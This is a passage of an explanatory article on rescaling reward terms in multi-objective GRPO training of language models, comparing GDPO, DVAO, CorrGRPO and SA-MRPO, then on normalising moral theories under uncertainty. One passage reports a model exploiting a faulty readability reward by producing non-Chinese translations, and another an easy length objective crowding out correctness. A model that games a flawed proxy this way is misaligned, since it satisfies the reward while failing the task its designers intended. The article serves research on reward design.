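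In very large groups with uncorrelated terms, a term's correlation with the GRPO advantage is provably its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Rescaling the terms to equal standard deviations before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

In one test, an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards each time. All three reflected how good the action was, but with added random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest and therefore least informative reward had the most influence under GRPO, which learned slowly or not at all to improve the other two. MO-GRPO improved all three.

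The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one term for accuracy and one for readability. Text in languages other than Chinese could also score well on the readability measure. The table shows how often each model's output wasn't Chinese and how often a judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's. The last two columns show the results after the researchers added a large penalty to the readability term for text in other languages.

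| Method | Not Chinese | Preferred | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Rescaling limited the damage from a faulty proxy that nobody had yet corrected. Once the researchers corrected it, GRPO did nearly as well.

When two terms pull in opposite directions, giving them equal influence can leave the model almost unchanged, as with the tie in the example. Ichihara and colleagues combined two terms, one from a reward model that tends to favour long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome if both terms matter, but they warn that equal weighting may be wrong for terms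 of unequal importance, such as safety and style.

A designer can also measure each term's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and keep them fixed. In a Japanese translation test, this worked almost as well as recalculating them for every group, so having a sensible scale may matter more than updating it. But the fixed values didn't suit other data and made learning on it unstable. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed statistics to train a medical model, then adjusts the weights for difficulty, risk and overlap between terms.

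### GDPO and the size of the imbalance

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, rescales each term within its group, adds the weighted results, and then rescales the total across all the prompts in a training batch. This preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two terms. One response may score higher on both terms, or score higher on one and tie on the second. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases because dividing by the spread of the total rewards removes the difference. Before the final rescaling, GDPO's advantages are twice as large when one response scores higher on both terms as when it scores higher on only one.

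In a tool-calling setup where correctness has six times the range of format, GDPO did better than GRPO on both. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread produced no correctly formatted answers. Leaving out the division changes the size of the advantages but not the relative influence of the terms, so it can't correct the imbalance.

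Rescaling didn't solve the problem of one objective being much easier than another. In a maths test, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, it reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Halving the weight on length had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit.

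Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without an answer key, using one reward term for how often the model's sampled answers agreed and another for its confidence in its own words. They measured the imbalance between the terms by comparing their *gradients*, which show how strongly each term pushes the model to change. When they added the terms before rescaling, the confidence gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement gradient. Rescaling each term separately brought the two gradients to the same order of magnitude. After 280 training steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 67.2%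 of the problems in a school maths test with separate rescaling and 46.5% without it.

### Evidence against equal influence

Other groups have had less success with GDPO. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve maths problems within a length limit.

| Method | Average accuracy | Responses within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Plain weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% |
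| Each term rescaled, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

GDPO made the model worse at maths than it was before training. Separate rescaling alone probably didn't cause this, because the version that kept the rescaling but dropped GDPO's batch step did about as well as the plain sum, though no better.

DVAO, the most successful method in this test, multiplies each rescaled term by its weight and its spread. Multiplying by the spread cancels the division done in rescaling, so the terms have the same relative influence as in the plain weighted sum, and only the size of the advantages changes. In the example with four responses, DVAO gives the correct but less safe responses an advantage of 0.82 and the others −0.82.

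*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the balance between the terms unchanged. It divides the summed reward by a number based on the correlations between the terms instead of by the standard deviation of the sum. This changes how strongly the model learns from each prompt, but not which responses it favours. On four coding tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. For three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other.

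These results suggest that the size of the updates can matter as much as the balance between terms. They don't show that a small term is protected from being swamped without rescaling. In the four-response example, correctness and safety are perfectly opposed, so CorrGRPO's formula divides by almost zero and would push the model extremely hard towards the correct but less safe responses.

### Noise, weights and severe failures

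Rescaling magnifies small differences whether or not they mean anything. In the example, a safety gap of 0.1 counts as much as the gap between a right and a wrong answer, and a gap of only 0.001 caused by an inconsistent judge would count just as much. This can be a serious problem in GRPO, where *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards is ten times smaller, this minimum is 100 times larger, if nothing else changes.

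GDPO also changes the designer's weights from one prompt to the next. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that it in effect divides each term's weight by the term's spread on that prompt. If a designer gives correctness a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 1, the spreads in the example, 0.5 and 0.05, make the effective weights 6 and 20. Safety then counts more than three times as much as correctness, although the designer wanted the reverse. On a prompt where the safety scores vary more, correctness could again count for more than safety.

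The same paper describes a group in which all four responses pass the format check and have length scores between 0.61 and 0.76. The format term has no effect because it is constant, while GDPO scales the small differences in length scores up to full size. This may waste learning on noise, but it is only one of three possible explanations the paper gives for its results, and they weren't tested separately.

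Dividing by the spread can also hide how bad a failure is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two different rewards, a larger penalty for the worse response doesn't make its advantage more negative. For example, if one of 16 responses breaks a safety rule, its rescaled safety score is −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. Rescaling therefore also limits the score, and the limit depends on the number of responses in the group.

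Rescaling can let a severe failure hide a mild one. Suppose four responses lose 0, 0, 1 and 100 points for safety. Their rescaled scores are 0.59, 0.59, 0.56 and −1.73, so the mild violation scores almost as well as no violation. If the designer caps the penalty at 2 points before rescaling, the scores become 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, and the model has a clear reason to avoid both violations. A cap can therefore make rescaling work better by keeping one extreme value from determining the scale of the whole term.

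### Giving less weight to nearly satisfied terms

Because rescaling stretches small differences, a term can keep its influence after it has almost reached its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a correction called SA-MRPO. It rescales each term as GDPO does, but replaces the term's weight w with

w × (1 − s)^γ.

Here s is the term's average score in the current batch, scaled from 0 (its minimum) to 1 (its maximum). The exponent γ controls how quickly the weight falls. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. With γ = 1, a term at half its maximum keeps half its weight, and one at 95% keeps 5%.

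The researchers trained Qwen models to give correct answers of limited length, in some cases with a required format. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with a gain of 5 percentage points on one set of competition problems. Its responses exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15, but never more than 1.7% of the time. Each setup had only one training run. In a coding test, SA-MRPO passed more test cases on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed or failed to compile more often on three of the four.

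A larger γ strengthened this trade-off. In another experiment, with three runs per setting, raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the average correctness score from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length score from 0.986 to 0.899. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't require a satisfied objective to stay satisfied. If its score falls, its weight rises again, but the designer can't impose a minimum score.

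This matters if the nearly satisfied term is safety, because an average of 0.95 may be nearly perfect for formatting but could be far too low for safety. In the four-response example, safety averages 0.95 and correctness 0.5. With equal starting weights and γ = 1, their new weights are 0.05 and 0.5, so the correct but less safe responses win again. The designer would have to give safety ten times the starting weight of correctness to restore the tie.

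The formula also treats a low average score as room for improvement, even if the score is low because the judge is unreliable. To test this, the researchers set about 30% of the length scores to zero regardless of length. SA-MRPO lost less correctness than GDPO (2 to 3 percentage points versus 5.9, out of training gains of roughly 10 to 12 points), but these were again single runs.

### Rescaling moral views

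Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. If they averaged the values that the theories assign to an outcome, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true, a theory that assigns much larger values than the others would dominate the average. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 would make it count 1,000 times as much without changing how it ranks the options.

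Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views that a person considers equally likely. One has no limit on value, one has an upper and a lower limit, and one has only an upper limit.

| Outcome | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
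| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

According to the averages, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is about as good as a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction. But almost all of the −3,334 comes from the view with only an upper limit. That view's cap on good outcomes doesn't stop it from dominating any choice that risks the worst outcome.

The averages also depend on setting the gap between extinction and the best future to 1 on every view. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord discussed statistical alternatives in a 2020 paper. *Range normalisation* makes the gap between the worst and best outcomes equal on every view. *Variance normalisation* makes the standard deviation of each view's values equal, given probabilities for the outcomes. This is much like dividing each reward term by its spread, except that it rescales moral views instead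 of reward terms.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so their worst futures should have the same value. The two views with an upper limit seem to agree about good outcomes, so their best futures should have the same value. If that value is 1, the best future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits, and the worst is worth −10,000.

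They apply the methods to a choice between two options. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The next table uses the values above and treats the dystopia as the worst feasible future. Extinction is worth 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows.

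| What is equal on all views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation, four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation, worst outcome very unlikely | 0.68 | −2.18 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

The recommendation changes even between the two rows that use variance normalisation. The first gives each outcome a 25% chance. The second gives the best future 10%, common-sense utopia 50%, extinction 39.99% and the worst future 0.01%. When the worst future is this unlikely, the standard deviation of the view with only an upper limit falls from about 4,330 to 100. Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so this view counts 43 times as heavily against the upside-focused option. With their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill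 found the two options nearly equal under variance normalisation, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject range normalisation, which divides a view's values by the gap between its best and worst futures, because that gap can depend on how much of the universe humanity could affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a view with no limits on value, the gap grew by the same factor. Range normalisation would therefore have given the view less than a billionth of its former influence on choices whose effects hadn't changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd that discovering a larger universe should make such a view almost irrelevant.

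They find variance normalisation and pairwise comparison more plausible. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the view with no limits than on either of the other two views. The view with no limits therefore tends to determine the choice between options that are all better than extinction, even for someone who thinks value probably has a limit.
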